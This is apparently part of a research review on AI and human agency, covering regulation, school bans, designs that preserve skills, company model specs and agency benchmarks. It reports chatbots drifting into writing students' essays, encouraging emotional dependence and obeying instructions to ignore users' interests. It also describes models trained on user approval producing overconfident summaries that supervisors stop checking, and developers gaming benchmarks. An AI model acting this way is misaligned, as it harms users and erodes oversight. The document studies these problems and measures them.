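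The measures in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act differ in how far they interfere with users. The act would ban "dark patterns", which *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out. This ban resembles a law against fraud. The act would also require an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), which leaves adults free to keep using them. For minors only, it would ban loot boxes, which are random prizes that players pay for in video games, so the paternalism is mostly confined to children. A separate proposal would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's global annual turnover (Benton, *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, 2026).

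Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's results suggest that an off switch would somewhat reduce use among people who found the switch. The switch might not make them happier, since Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing when X users switched to the algorithmic feed. A supporter of self-government could still want the switch, because it would give users more say over their own attention.

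California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors feeds ranked by their past behaviour unless a parent consents. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of California's law. New York's law was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completed the detailed rules. These laws leave the decision to parents, who know their children better than a legislature does but may click "agree" without thinking.

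Limits that people did not choose for themselves may also achieve less than hoped. In 2019, China limited minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no sign of a reduction. Their data covered players of all ages, so the study could have missed a fall in heavy gaming among children.

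### Companion chatbots for minors

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* covers AI systems as well as social media. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* reports that the proposal would bar children under 13 from creating social media accounts and restrict access in stages for those under 15. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

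According to Roeingh, Article 14 of the proposal would require companies whose companions or general chatbots are accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The companies would also have to assess the risks before release and, unless they were very small, keep monitoring those risks afterwards. Social networks and games could not switch a chatbot on automatically or encourage minors to use it.

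The difficulty is that dependency builds up slowly. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but after months of them she may be turning to the companion instead of other people. A company has to predict this before release, for a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike. The proposal does not define where comfort ends and dependency begins. It also does not expressly cover training, where a chatbot can learn its warm and agreeable manner.

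A firmer rule would stop chatbots, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. It has an exception for safety, because a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts could miss a warning the next day. The rule is meant to protect minors' relationships, and it would make companion chatbots less absorbing, but it could also make chatbot tutors worse. A tutor needs to remember that a pupil keeps getting fractions wrong. And a fifteen-year-old who had asked a chatbot not to give her finished answers, so that she would keep learning, might have to ask again every evening.

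Although the law has not passed, researchers could test its main idea by randomly assigning teenagers who already use AI companions to a version with memory or one without. After several months, they could ask the teenagers how much time they spent with friends and how they felt when the companion was unavailable. The study would need close medical supervision and parents' consent.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires less. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind her at least every three hours that it is not human and that she should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The reminders support awareness, but a child can know that she is talking to a machine and still depend on it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in October 2025 because he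 feared it would amount to a ban. He argued that young people have to learn to use AI safely, and that the state could not prepare them by keeping AI from them. His argument applies Mill's point about practice to children, whom Mill had exempted.

### Two school districts

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, went further than Newsom would have liked. In September 2026, New York announced a ban on students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Education Week covered both bans in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

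Schools have a better claim than most to decide for others because their students are children. A child who never learns to write an argument cannot later choose between writing her own and delegating it to AI. Schools can also lift a moratorium on AI use, but nobody knows how well a sixteen-year-old could make up for years of missed practice.

It is too early to know what effect either ban has had, and the evidence on AI and learning supports only part of the case for them. A blanket ban excludes unrestricted chatbots, but it also excludes the kind of tutor that largely avoided harm in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues. New York has banned AI at the ages where Rismanchian and colleagues found the least evidence of students using it to avoid work, although younger children have had less access to chatbots and have more left to learn.

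A ban is also hardest to enforce on homework, where the damage probably happens. A teacher can keep chatbots out of her classroom but not out of her students' homes. The AI lessons that raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone were led by teachers. A district that banned such lessons would lose the more promising use of AI, while students could still use chatbots for homework, which is more worrying.

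The paternalistic case is weaker still for older students in Los Angeles. Some are months from adulthood, when they will be free to use chatbots as they like. The school could forbid AI for certain work, as many schools do with calculators, and allow it for the rest.

The moratorium gives Los Angeles a chance to find out. When the district is ready to lift the moratorium, it could pick the first schools by lottery and compare their students with those at schools still waiting, using exams taken without AI.

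## Building and testing AI systems that support human agency

Schools, hospitals and parents have to decide which AI systems to allow. Researchers have proposed many ways to design AI so that people keep their abilities while using it, and have built tests of how well chatbots support human agency. There is fair evidence that some designs make people think harder while they use the AI, but very little evidence that any design preserves people's abilities for years.

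### Giving the AI a separate job

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) discuss domain-specific autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own decisions in one field, such as medicine or driving. It requires competence in that field and values that are really her own. They accept that losing some of this autonomy, such as the ability to write code alone, can be worthwhile if people do better with AI. They worry much more about people losing their judgement or control over their values.

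Designers of many AI systems have the AI do the task and leave the person to correct it. People do this badly because their attention drifts when mistakes are rare, and they no longer practise the task. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which the quality of consultants' problem-solving was 23% lower when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. Today's models would write a better draft, but the consultants would still have to find its mistakes.

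The alternative is to let the person do the whole task and give the AI a supporting or separate role. Drivers who trust a self-driving car react more slowly when they need to. Researchers saw no such delay with systems that leave the driver in control and only nudge the steering wheel or change the pedal pressure. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) replaced one of them with an AI system that read the scans independently, and followed up whenever either reader suspected cancer. Screening became more sensitive and took less work.

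The remaining radiologist reads every scan without seeing the AI's assessment, so she gets as much practice as before. The profession gets less practice, because each scan now needs one radiologist instead of two. Separate roles are also impossible for some tasks, such as writing a letter, where a person and a chatbot are bound to interfere with each other's work.

### Warnings about bad advice

A radiologist can tell when a patient didn't hold his breath during an MRI scan and knows that this spoils the image. People who use AI advice rarely get such clues, since a wrong diagnosis can read as fluently as a right one. Buijsman and colleagues therefore want designers to build in "defeaters", information that gives the user a reason to doubt the advice.

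A defeater may cast doubt on the system's reliability. For instance, software can detect that a patient is very unlike those in the AI's training data and warn the doctor. A defeater may also point to a different conclusion. NarxCare estimates whether a patient who requests opioids might be addicted, based on everything the patient has bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. A note that a vet had prescribed them would give the doctor reason to ignore the resulting alarm.

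In the experiments that Buijsman and colleagues review, popular techniques for explaining an AI's output did not help people reject wrong advice or accept right advice. They admit that nobody has yet shown that defeaters, which warn users that the AI may be wrong, work better than explanations. Doctors would probably learn to ignore a system that warned them about every third patient.

NarxCare also shows that a warning is useless if doctors cannot safely act on it. Doctors who prescribe more than the system advises may be labelled overprescribers and can lose their licences. A hospital or regulator that treats disagreement with the AI as misconduct keeps doctors from using their own judgement, however well the interface is designed.

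Influence on people's values is harder to warn about. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an AI assistant that favoured one side. Both their writing and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned towards that side. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, compared with 30% when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", meaning small interruptions that prompt people to reflect. Someone who had written down her opinion before opening the assistant could at least see whether it had changed. It is unknown whether such interruptions protect people's values over months.

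### Thinking before seeing the answer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) consider people who supervise AI agents. These users have to approve one action after another, often too quickly to understand each one, and many stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI therefore weakens the abilities that supervision requires, and they propose remedies.

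| Measure | How it works | Likely drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit first | The user records her own view before she sees the AI's recommendation | It takes time on every case |
| Choose when to look | The user decides whether and when to see the AI's answer | People in a hurry may always look |
| Ask for reasons | At important moments, a prompt asks what evidence would change her mind | She may type anything to get past it |
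| Practise unaided | People regularly do the task without AI | Their results may be worse meanwhile |
| Rotate | People switch between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI | Work loses continuity |
| Plant errors | Managers insert known mistakes to see whether reviewers still catch them | Managers may use the results against staff |

The best-known evidence for making people think before they accept AI advice comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports an experiment with 199 people. Some had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or make their own decision before seeing it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who simply received a recommendation with an explanation.

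Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The designs also helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking, and such people were already less likely to follow a chatbot's mistakes in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Requiring people to think first may therefore give the least help to those who need it most. The experiment measured decisions made with AI available, so it doesn't show whether committing to an answer before seeing the AI's preserves skill. It plausibly does, because it gives people practice. Most of the measures in the table still need testing with people who supervise AI agents.

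Users' dislike of these designs matters because companies often train AI systems on user approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could create a feedback loop. For example, a tired supervisor might approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the developer counts her approval as a success, training will produce more confident summaries with fewer awkward details, and the next plan will be even easier to approve without reading.

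### A doctor with a diagnostic assistant

Suppose a hospital doctor sees 20 patients in an eight-hour shift, and an AI assistant suggests a diagnosis for each. She is right 80% of the time on her own, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. To help her keep her skill, the hospital hides the AI's diagnosis until she has entered her own.

They will both be right about 72% of the patients (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong about 2%. For the other 26%, exactly one of them is right. If she picks the right diagnosis in a fraction *r* of those disagreements, her overall accuracy is

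72% + 26% × *r*

She would be right 90% of the time if she always accepted the AI's diagnosis. To do better, she has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly (18 ÷ 26). If she thought hard about each one but did no better than a coin toss, her accuracy would be 85%, and her patients would have been safer if she had followed the AI's advice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis which found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would do alone, especially when the AI is better than the person.

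A good defeater could help her. Suppose the software flags a fifth of her patients as unusual, and 60% of the AI's mistakes involve those patients. The AI is then right for 70% of flagged patients and 95% of the rest. If she is still right for 80% of the flagged patients, she can rely on her own judgment for them and on the AI for everyone else, and be right 92% of the time. This advantage disappears if unusual patients are as hard for her as they are for the AI.

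The procedure also takes her about 35 minutes a shift, or roughly 7% of her day, if entering a diagnosis takes a minute and each disagreement takes another three. A hospital could reasonably skip the procedure for suspected sepsis, where delay is dangerous.

The arrangement becomes less worthwhile for the hospital as the AI improves. If the AI were right 97% of the time, she would have to settle about 89% of disagreements correctly to improve on it. The hospital would then be paying mostly for her practice, which is useful if the AI fails or if she has to explain a decision to a family. *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that a worker who is less accurate than the AI lowers output while she learns. Her skill would also help her get other jobs, so a hospital that expects her to leave has less reason to pay for her to develop it.

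If the doctor treated every tenth patient without the AI, she would misdiagnose about one more patient in every hundred. She can avoid this by committing to her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's, because she then practises on every patient and the AI still checks her diagnosis before treatment begins. The hospital should plant errors only in old cases whose outcomes it knows, since nobody should put a false diagnosis into a living patient's notes.

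Regular tests on old cases would also give the hospital better evidence than it has now. The fall in detection among Polish colonoscopy doctors is one of the main reasons for worry, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that their detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if they had lost skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that when an experienced doctor's skill does decline, the loss is visible in her assessments and can in principle be remedied simply by giving her back the practice. A trainee who has always had the AI has no earlier scores for comparison, so the hospital should test trainees before it gives them the AI.

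### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Most people use general chatbots and will never use a system that a hospital has set up so carefully. The makers of these chatbots have published rules about dependence and engagement.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its chatbot, Claude, to behave. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, so Claude should simply write the code. Claude should respond differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. When people seek emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does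 them good and not out of compulsion. The constitution also tells Claude not to moralise or be paternalistic.

This is close to Frankfurt's idea that a desire is one's own if one endorses it, and it has the same difficulty. Claude has to guess from a few lines of text what a stranger would endorse on reflection. If a student says she wants to learn to write, Claude can easily protect that goal, but if she only pastes in an essay question, Claude may well write the essay for her.

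OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, promises to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It mentions autonomy alongside users' ability to use and customise the tool, so it seems to mean the freedom to choose how to use ChatGPT, including letting it think for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that ChatGPT should aim to benefit users, not to raise revenue or to keep them on the site when that does them no good. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company also trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to it, using clinicians' advice on what unhealthy attachment looks like.

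These rules are better than none, because outsiders can hold the companies to them. OpenAI has also started testing whether its models follow the rules, as *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes. But a model could follow every rule and still leave its users less capable if the rules are wrong or people use it in ways nobody foresaw.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also added a study mode to ChatGPT and a learning mode to Claude, which ask students guiding questions instead of giving them the answer. The closest evidence for these modes is the tutor that largely avoided harm in the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, but the researchers chose which students used that tutor. Students using study mode can turn it off when it becomes annoying, which is probably when they have the most to learn.

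OpenAI also reminds users to take a break during long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggested similar breaks as a way to tell whether people continue out of interest or impulse. To test whether the reminders help, OpenAI could record how many people stop when they see one and ask them the next day whether they were glad they had stopped.

### Six behaviours in HumanAgencyBench

Outsiders can test chatbots. In *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) scored 20 models on six behaviours they believe support human agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers then selected a varied set of 500 from the best 2,000.

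| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromic numbers, above money | 41.6% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false statement | 30.7% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision for her | 38.7% |
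| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |

Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for every fault. In the learning tests, a reply lost seven points for giving the final answer, five for giving a method that required no thought from the student, and four for asking no guiding questions. A reply that gave away the answer but was otherwise perfect would score 30%, which is about the average.

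Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 23.3%. Scores also varied widely among OpenAI's models. On deferring important decisions, o3 scored 48.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Only a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually asked clarifying questions, and it did so less often when Sturgeon and colleagues added almost anything to the message, even an instruction to be helpful. All these models are now old, so the scores are more useful as a baseline than for choosing a model.

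The scoring depends on a contestable view of agency. An assistant loses points for making a decision that an adult has explicitly asked it to make, although a user under stress might, on reflection, endorse handing over the decision. The researchers acknowledge that some users would reasonably prefer assistants with lower scores.

People also disagree about what a good reply looks like. When 468 people scored a sample of the replies, o3's scores agreed moderately with their average (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual people's scores agreed less with the average of the others (0.32). o3 and people agreed least on encouraging learning (0.29), so o3's score for that is the least reliable, though schools would care about it most.

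### Tests of longer conversations

A chatbot may respond well at first but give in later, which a test of a single reply cannot detect. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer test that uses longer conversations. It covers ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each of its 809 metrics measures one behaviour that is either good or bad for users. A language model plays a teenager or an adult who puts the chatbot under pressure, and another model judges the conversation.

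| Area | Showed good behaviour | Avoided bad behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The models did worst on learning. In one conversation, a chatbot began by asking a student for her own ideas and ended by writing her a thesis, an outline and a complete essay. In another, it gave a balanced account of a job offer and then, when the user pressed for a definite answer, told him to turn it down. Writing the essay was a clear failure if the student was there to learn. The job advice is harder to fault, since a trusted friend might also give an opinion if someone kept asking.

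In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. This figure seems to represent one success in 60 conversations, since each metric has six scenarios and ten models. The sample is small, but the result is still poor, and it looks bad for companies that have promised not to foster dependence.

The reported differences between teenagers and adults are weaker evidence. Models were 26.7 percentage points less likely to give teenagers than adults small steps to try by themselves, which would be a gap of eight conversations out of 30. If models passed about half the time, chance alone could produce gaps that large on roughly 40 of the 809 metrics.

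The MIT Media Lab checked the automated judge against people. Its own experts agreed with 80.5% of the verdicts they assessed, and most outside experts agreed with the judge on 83.3% of the examples, though they often disagreed with one another. The imaginary users push harder than most real ones, so the scores do not measure how often these things happen in ordinary use.

*Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models replied to clients' messages from 1,576 real conversations with human counsellors. Trained clinical reviewers scored a sample of the replies. The paper's risk index runs from 0 to 1 and averages four scores: taking over the client's decisions, misjudging the client's feelings, style and safety, and serious warning signs. The models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages, with Claude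 lowest and GPT highest. They responded well to signs of danger but hardly adjusted when a client asked them to fix her problem.

All five models asked fewer open questions over the course of ten turns, which Badawi and colleagues see as a drift towards dependence. But the clients had been talking to a human counsellor, so the test cannot show how they would have responded to the chatbot. A counsellor may also have good reason to ask open questions at first and give more advice later. Scoring the original counsellors' replies on the same scale would show how much of the drift is specific to AI.

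HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests whether a chatbot can be made to act against its users' interests. ForkLog reports that 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but ten acted harmfully when told to ignore human interests. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports 14 models rather than 15, tested on 800 scenarios, and finds nearly all the models weak at respecting users' attention. The response to harmful instructions matters because other companies build products on these models and write hidden instructions for them. For example, a maker of companion apps could tell a well-behaved model to keep people talking.

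### What a score cannot show about a person

Badawi and colleagues look for a harm they call "cognitive atrophy", but they measure only chatbots' replies and acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone's thinking got worse. MIT Media Lab likewise warns that passing its tests does not show that users become more autonomous.

A chatbot's good replies don't always make a person more capable. Suppose a chatbot asks a student excellent guiding questions. She may guess until it confirms an answer, or take her homework to another chatbot. She may work through every question but forget what she learned by the end of the school year. Or she may have learned the material from her father, and the chatbot is wrongly credited. A chatbot whose replies score badly could also leave someone better off, if it fills out the forms that used to take up her evenings and she uses that time to learn the piano.

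Simulating a longer relationship would not solve this. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, by the developer of HumaneBench, describes a proposal to simulate a year of conversations and see how they affect a simulated user's ability to learn. But a simulated user loses a skill only if the programmers have assumed that people like her would lose it, and the test was meant to find out whether they do.

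In *COMBODIED AGENTS*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure whether people retain capacities such as understanding and competence, as well as whether the AI finished the task. In their example, an older person misses a dose of medicine. An AI system could send a reminder or have a robot fetch the pill, and either would count as success by the usual standards. But neither action would show whether the person forgot, felt confused or had decided not to take it. To find out, their system would combine sensors with a long-term memory of the person's life. That could help someone with dementia stay independent, but they would have to accept a lot of surveillance.

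Researchers could check whether existing tests of chatbots predict their effects on people by randomly assigning people to one of five chatbots with very different scores, then testing what they can do on their own after six months. If the people's results came out in the same order as the chatbots' scores, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because the chance of a full match is 1 in 120. The order might also match for learning but not, for example, for making decisions, in which case schools would know which scores to ignore.

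### When developers train for the test

When a company trains its chatbot to score well on a test, the score tends to stop being a good measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sturgeon et al. and Badawi et al. have published their data, which lets others check their work but also lets developers train their chatbots on the test data.

Badawi and colleagues count open questions in a chatbot's favour because they invite the user to think. A company could raise its chatbot's score by ending every reply with one, but this is also a good way to keep someone talking. The chatbot might ask the woman with the angry brother how his message made her feel, then what it reminded her of, and continue until one in the morning. These questions would still count as support for her reflection.

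Using several measures makes this harder. HumanAgencyBench deducts points for generic questions, and ImpactBench penalises attempts to keep the user talking, so a chatbot that asked endless questions should lose on these benchmarks any points it gained on others. Testers can also keep some scenarios secret and replace them often. None of this helps if the people who write the metrics share a mistaken idea of what supports agency, because a company that trained its chatbot to do well on every metric would spread the mistake to all its users.

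People, like AI systems, can learn to score well on a test without getting better at what it is meant to measure. If a hospital judged its doctors by how long they spent reviewing AI advice, some would leave the page open while they answered email. Planting errors in the advice would make the test harder to game, because doctors would have to find them, but after a year they may have learned what planted errors look like. Even a chatbot rewarded for how well its users do on a test without its help might coach them for that test and little else.

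## Teaching and practising agency in schools and workplaces

However well developers train and test their chatbots, people still have to decide what to ask for, what to accept and what to do themselves. Several frameworks for cultivating agency are therefore aimed at students, workers and institutions rather than AI developers. They define agency differently and sometimes imply opposite advice for the same person. None of the people who proposed them reports testing whether their framework makes anyone more capable, so the case for each rests mostly on its reasoning.

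### Harvard's framework and Bandura's theory

The psychologist Albert Bandura defined agency as people's capability to influence their own functioning and the course of events by their actions. *Agency*, on his website, lists four functions through which people exercise it. They form intentions that include plans for carrying them out. They use forethought to set goals and anticipate likely results. They regulate themselves as they act, and they reflect on whether their thinking is sound and their pursuits are worthwhile, correcting themselves if necessary.

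Bandura also distinguished three forms of agency. People exercise individual agency over what they can control themselves, and collective agency when they pool their knowledge and resources. They exercise proxy agency when they get someone with more knowledge or means to act for them. On this account, delegating a task can be a way of exercising agency, provided the person delegating can influence whoever carries it out.

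*Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy* (Tench, 2026) combines these three forms with three kinds of literacy. Technical literacy means knowing how AI works in practice, market literacy means understanding the business models behind it, and self literacy means knowing who one is and is becoming. Tench, who works at the Center for Digital Thriving at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, wants teachers to use the nine combinations to find where students lack agency.

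| | Individual agency | Collective agency | Proxy agency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical literacy | Decide if, when and how to use AI | Be open about using it and learn together | Know how design and policy limit one's options |
| Market literacy | Choose what data to share | Campaign for safe and fair AI | Spot hidden incentives in tools and settings |
| Self literacy | Know one's values and limits | Agree on norms for using AI | Notice when an AI agent or a policy goes against one's values |

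The woman with the angry brother could use all three literacies. She might know that a chatbot cannot tell what her brother meant, that its maker may profit if she keeps talking to it, and that she wants to be a patient sister. But she might not remember any of this at midnight, and a lesson on business models may not help much.

*Educators and Youth Need AI Agency to Thrive* describes classroom exercises that the centre designed to go with the framework. In one, students sort possible uses of AI for a particular assignment into those that seem fine, those they are unsure about and those that cross a line. Another helps them talk about why they feel pressure to hide their AI use.

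Schools seem to need such conversations. In *Agency-Centered AI Literacy*, the centre reports a survey of more than 1,000 American public school teachers and principals. Of the teachers who had faced a dilemma about AI, 74% described one related to cheating. Teachers suspect cheating that they cannot prove and students cannot disprove, and some students deliberately write worse to avoid suspicion. Agreeing on rules openly could reduce this mistrust, but the centre does not report testing whether its exercises do this or change how students use AI.

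### Four sources of agency in education

In June 2025, researchers from several disciplines met at Marbach Castle in Germany to discuss agency in education. Their report, Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, defines agency much as Bandura does, but adds that people's choices should be informed and their control meaningful. It describes four ways to protect it:

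- **Human oversight:** people keep authority over AI systems, and nobody is responsible for more than they can actually control.
- **Complementarity:** AI does what it is good at and leaves people the decisions that need their judgement.
- **AI competencies:** students and teachers learn when to trust, question or override AI.
- **Relational emergence:** people, tools and institutions produce agency together, so schools have to design the whole arrangement.

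Close oversight of an AI tutor can conflict with pupils' privacy, because the school may have to record everything they type. This perhaps also makes pupils less willing to experiment. The participants also debated whether to teach people to cope with opaque systems or to demand explainable ones. They favoured doing both, because people need to be able to understand an explanation to use it.

Teaching people competencies may not be enough either, because they also have to want to use them. Viberg and colleagues cite a study by Demszky and colleagues (2025), in which giving teachers more agency in AI-supported professional training mostly benefited those who were already motivated to improve. If students respond similarly, a school that only offers them more choice could widen the gap between motivated students and the rest. The workshop produced ideas and questions, but not a programme that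 could be tested as a whole, and its participants called for long-term studies.

### What an essay should prove

Yao gives schools more specific advice. He treats agency as depending on the five abilities he thinks people would need even if AI worked perfectly, from choosing goals to taking part in shared practices. He does not define agency separately, and he calls the abilities a proposed minimum, not a validated scale.

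He worries most about what he calls capacity dissolution, in which an institution keeps producing good work while people lose the ability to explain, challenge or repair it. This differs from deskilling because it could happen even if a few specialists kept all their skills. For example, students might hand in better essays each year while becoming less able to defend them.

Yao compares three ways to assess such essays. A teacher can mark only the product, but may then certify an ability the student lacks. She can check that the student wrote it unaided, which ensures the student practises writing but encourages surveillance. Or she can test whether the student can account for the work, by asking the student to justify the sources briefly, compare an AI-generated claim with its original source, and reply to an unseen objection. Yao prefers this last method for most work done with AI, but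 would keep AI out of some tasks meant to build fluency or memory.

He also distinguishes formative friction, such as having to state a goal before asking for a plan, from exclusionary friction, such as having to fill in needless forms. The same requirement can be both. A spoken defence may let one student show that she understands her essay but prevent another, who stammers, from showing that he understands his. A teacher would have to let him answer in writing.

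### Agency that changes with the work

Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Who Is Doing the Thinking?*, examined what students contribute when they ask AI for help. Students in their first-year software engineering course at the University of Sydney could use AI and recorded their prompts in an ungraded journal. Shakiba and Chaffey use "student agency" to mean how far the student, rather than the AI, defines the problem. They sorted 962 prompts from 105 students into six tiers based on student agency, how much project-specific information the prompt contained, and how much of the system it addressed.

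| Tier | What the student does | Share of prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Hands over the whole problem | 15.8% |
| T1 | Looks up a fact or a method | 25.1% |
| T2 | Requests a particular component | 17.9% |
| T3 | Requests something and states the constraints it must meet | 5.3% |
| T4 | Supplies evidence from her own system and asks for a diagnosis | 12.4% |
| T5 | Sets out alternatives or constraints and explores possible designs | 23.6% |

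Exploring designs fell from 48% of prompts in the first week of the study, when students were working out what their software should do, to 9.5% in the last six weeks. Diagnosis rose from 6% to 18%, because students by then had software that could go wrong. Shakiba and Chaffey conclude that the tiers do not form a hierarchy. A student who asks why her formula returns a blank may be thinking as hard as when she compared designs.

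They also followed 27 students who kept journals in at least half the weeks. About 68% of the variation in tier was within students and 32% was between them, and the median student used five of the six tiers. This is good evidence against sorting students into those who think and those who delegate, but weaker evidence about why they vary, because the 68% also includes ordinary differences between prompts and mistakes in coding. Students also seemed to delegate more in weeks with deadlines, but the difference was not statistically reliable once the researchers accounted for some students submitting many more prompts than others.

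Another of their findings, that students rarely stated constraints even though the course had taught them to, depends heavily on who coded the prompts. When both researchers coded the same 261 prompts, the first put 29 in T5 that the second put in T3. If the second researcher had coded all 962 prompts in the same way, T3's share would have been about 16% instead of 5%, and T5's about 13%. The change over the project doesn't depend on this disagreement, since the two tiers together fell from 51% of prompts to 15%.

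Students chose what to record, so they may have left out prompts that just asked the AI to do the work. The researchers did not test what anyone learned. They advise against marking students by tier, because students would then write prompts to suit the marking scheme.

### A two-hour workshop

There is better evidence that teaching can change how students use AI in the short term. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised checking whether a prompt suited its purpose and whether the answer met that purpose. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

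Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for other pupils. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their own final answers were slightly better.

The pupils who attended the workshop may partly have become more suspicious of all suggestions, because they accepted somewhat fewer of the good prompts too, and Clerc and colleagues could not reliably distinguish the two effects. The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who had attended it missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers did not test pupils without the chatbot or check whether the effects lasted. They found that pupils' ratings of their own AI knowledge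 and self-awareness poorly predicted what they did, which is a good reason not to evaluate such lessons by questionnaire.

### Stanford's Human Agency Scale

At work, people also disagree about how much should be left to humans. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, developed the Human Agency Scale to describe how much human involvement a task needs:

- **H1:** the AI agent does the task alone.
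- **H2:** it needs a little human input to do the task as well as possible.
- **H3:** the person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** the AI needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues stress that higher levels are not inherently better. They advise developers to automate tasks at H1 and H2 and to build AI that works with people on the rest.

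Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks, and had 52 AI experts rate the same tasks. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the occupations. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, and two levels higher on 16.4%, according to the project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*. The two groups agreed on 26.9% of tasks. On the remaining tasks, about a quarter, workers thought less human involvement was needed than the experts did.

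The researchers describe the answers as the level of involvement workers want, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answered H4 may have expected the AI to make mistakes, without especially wanting to do the task. The gap is therefore partly a disagreement about what AI can do, and some of it should shrink as people gain experience with AI. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, and AI has improved a lot since early 2025. The experts rated mathematics as one of only two occupations that mostly needed continuous human involvement, which already looks out of date.

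Workers were also asked more directly what they wanted. They were positive about having AI fully take over 46.1% of the tasks, most often because this would free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, the figure was 17.1%. Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed, although this link was fairly weak. An employer who looked only at what AI could do would miss these differences.

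The scale's name is also slightly misleading, because being needed is different from having agency. An employee who has to click "approve" every ten seconds is continuously involved, so her task would count as H5, but she may have no influence over its purpose or result. She has less agency, in Bandura's sense, than a manager who chooses a goal and leaves an AI agent to pursue it at H1.

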